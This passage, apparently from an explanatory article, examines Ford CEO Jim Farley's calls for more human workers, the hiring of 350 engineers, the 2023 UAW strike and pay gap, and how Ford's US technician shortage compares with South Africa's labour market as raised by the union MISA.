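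Farley had called for more people in factories, building trades and repair shops. Rogelberg presented the hiring of the 350 specialists as part of these "repeated calls for more human workers", but the specialists are engineers, so hiring them does not fill those jobs.

Farley and the UAW both praise manual workers but disagree about their pay. American manufacturing jobs pay an average of about $51,890 a year, 22% less than the average American salary, according to Fortune (2025). In 2023, about 16,600 Ford employees joined a UAW strike that won higher wages. Farley called the strike "completely unnecessary" and said that raising trade workers' pay was not Ford's responsibility alone. He has instead asked for more spending on vocational training and apprenticeships, which would also give Ford more people to hire.

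Ford's shortage of technicians is more relevant to the work MISA's members do than its hiring of the 350 engineers. "I need 6,000 technicians in my dealerships on Monday morning," Farley said, and if that is true, Ford cannot yet do without people who repair cars. But that shortage is in the United States. In South Africa, where MISA put unemployment at 32.7%, employers may find it much easier to replace a worker with another person, whether or not they use AI.
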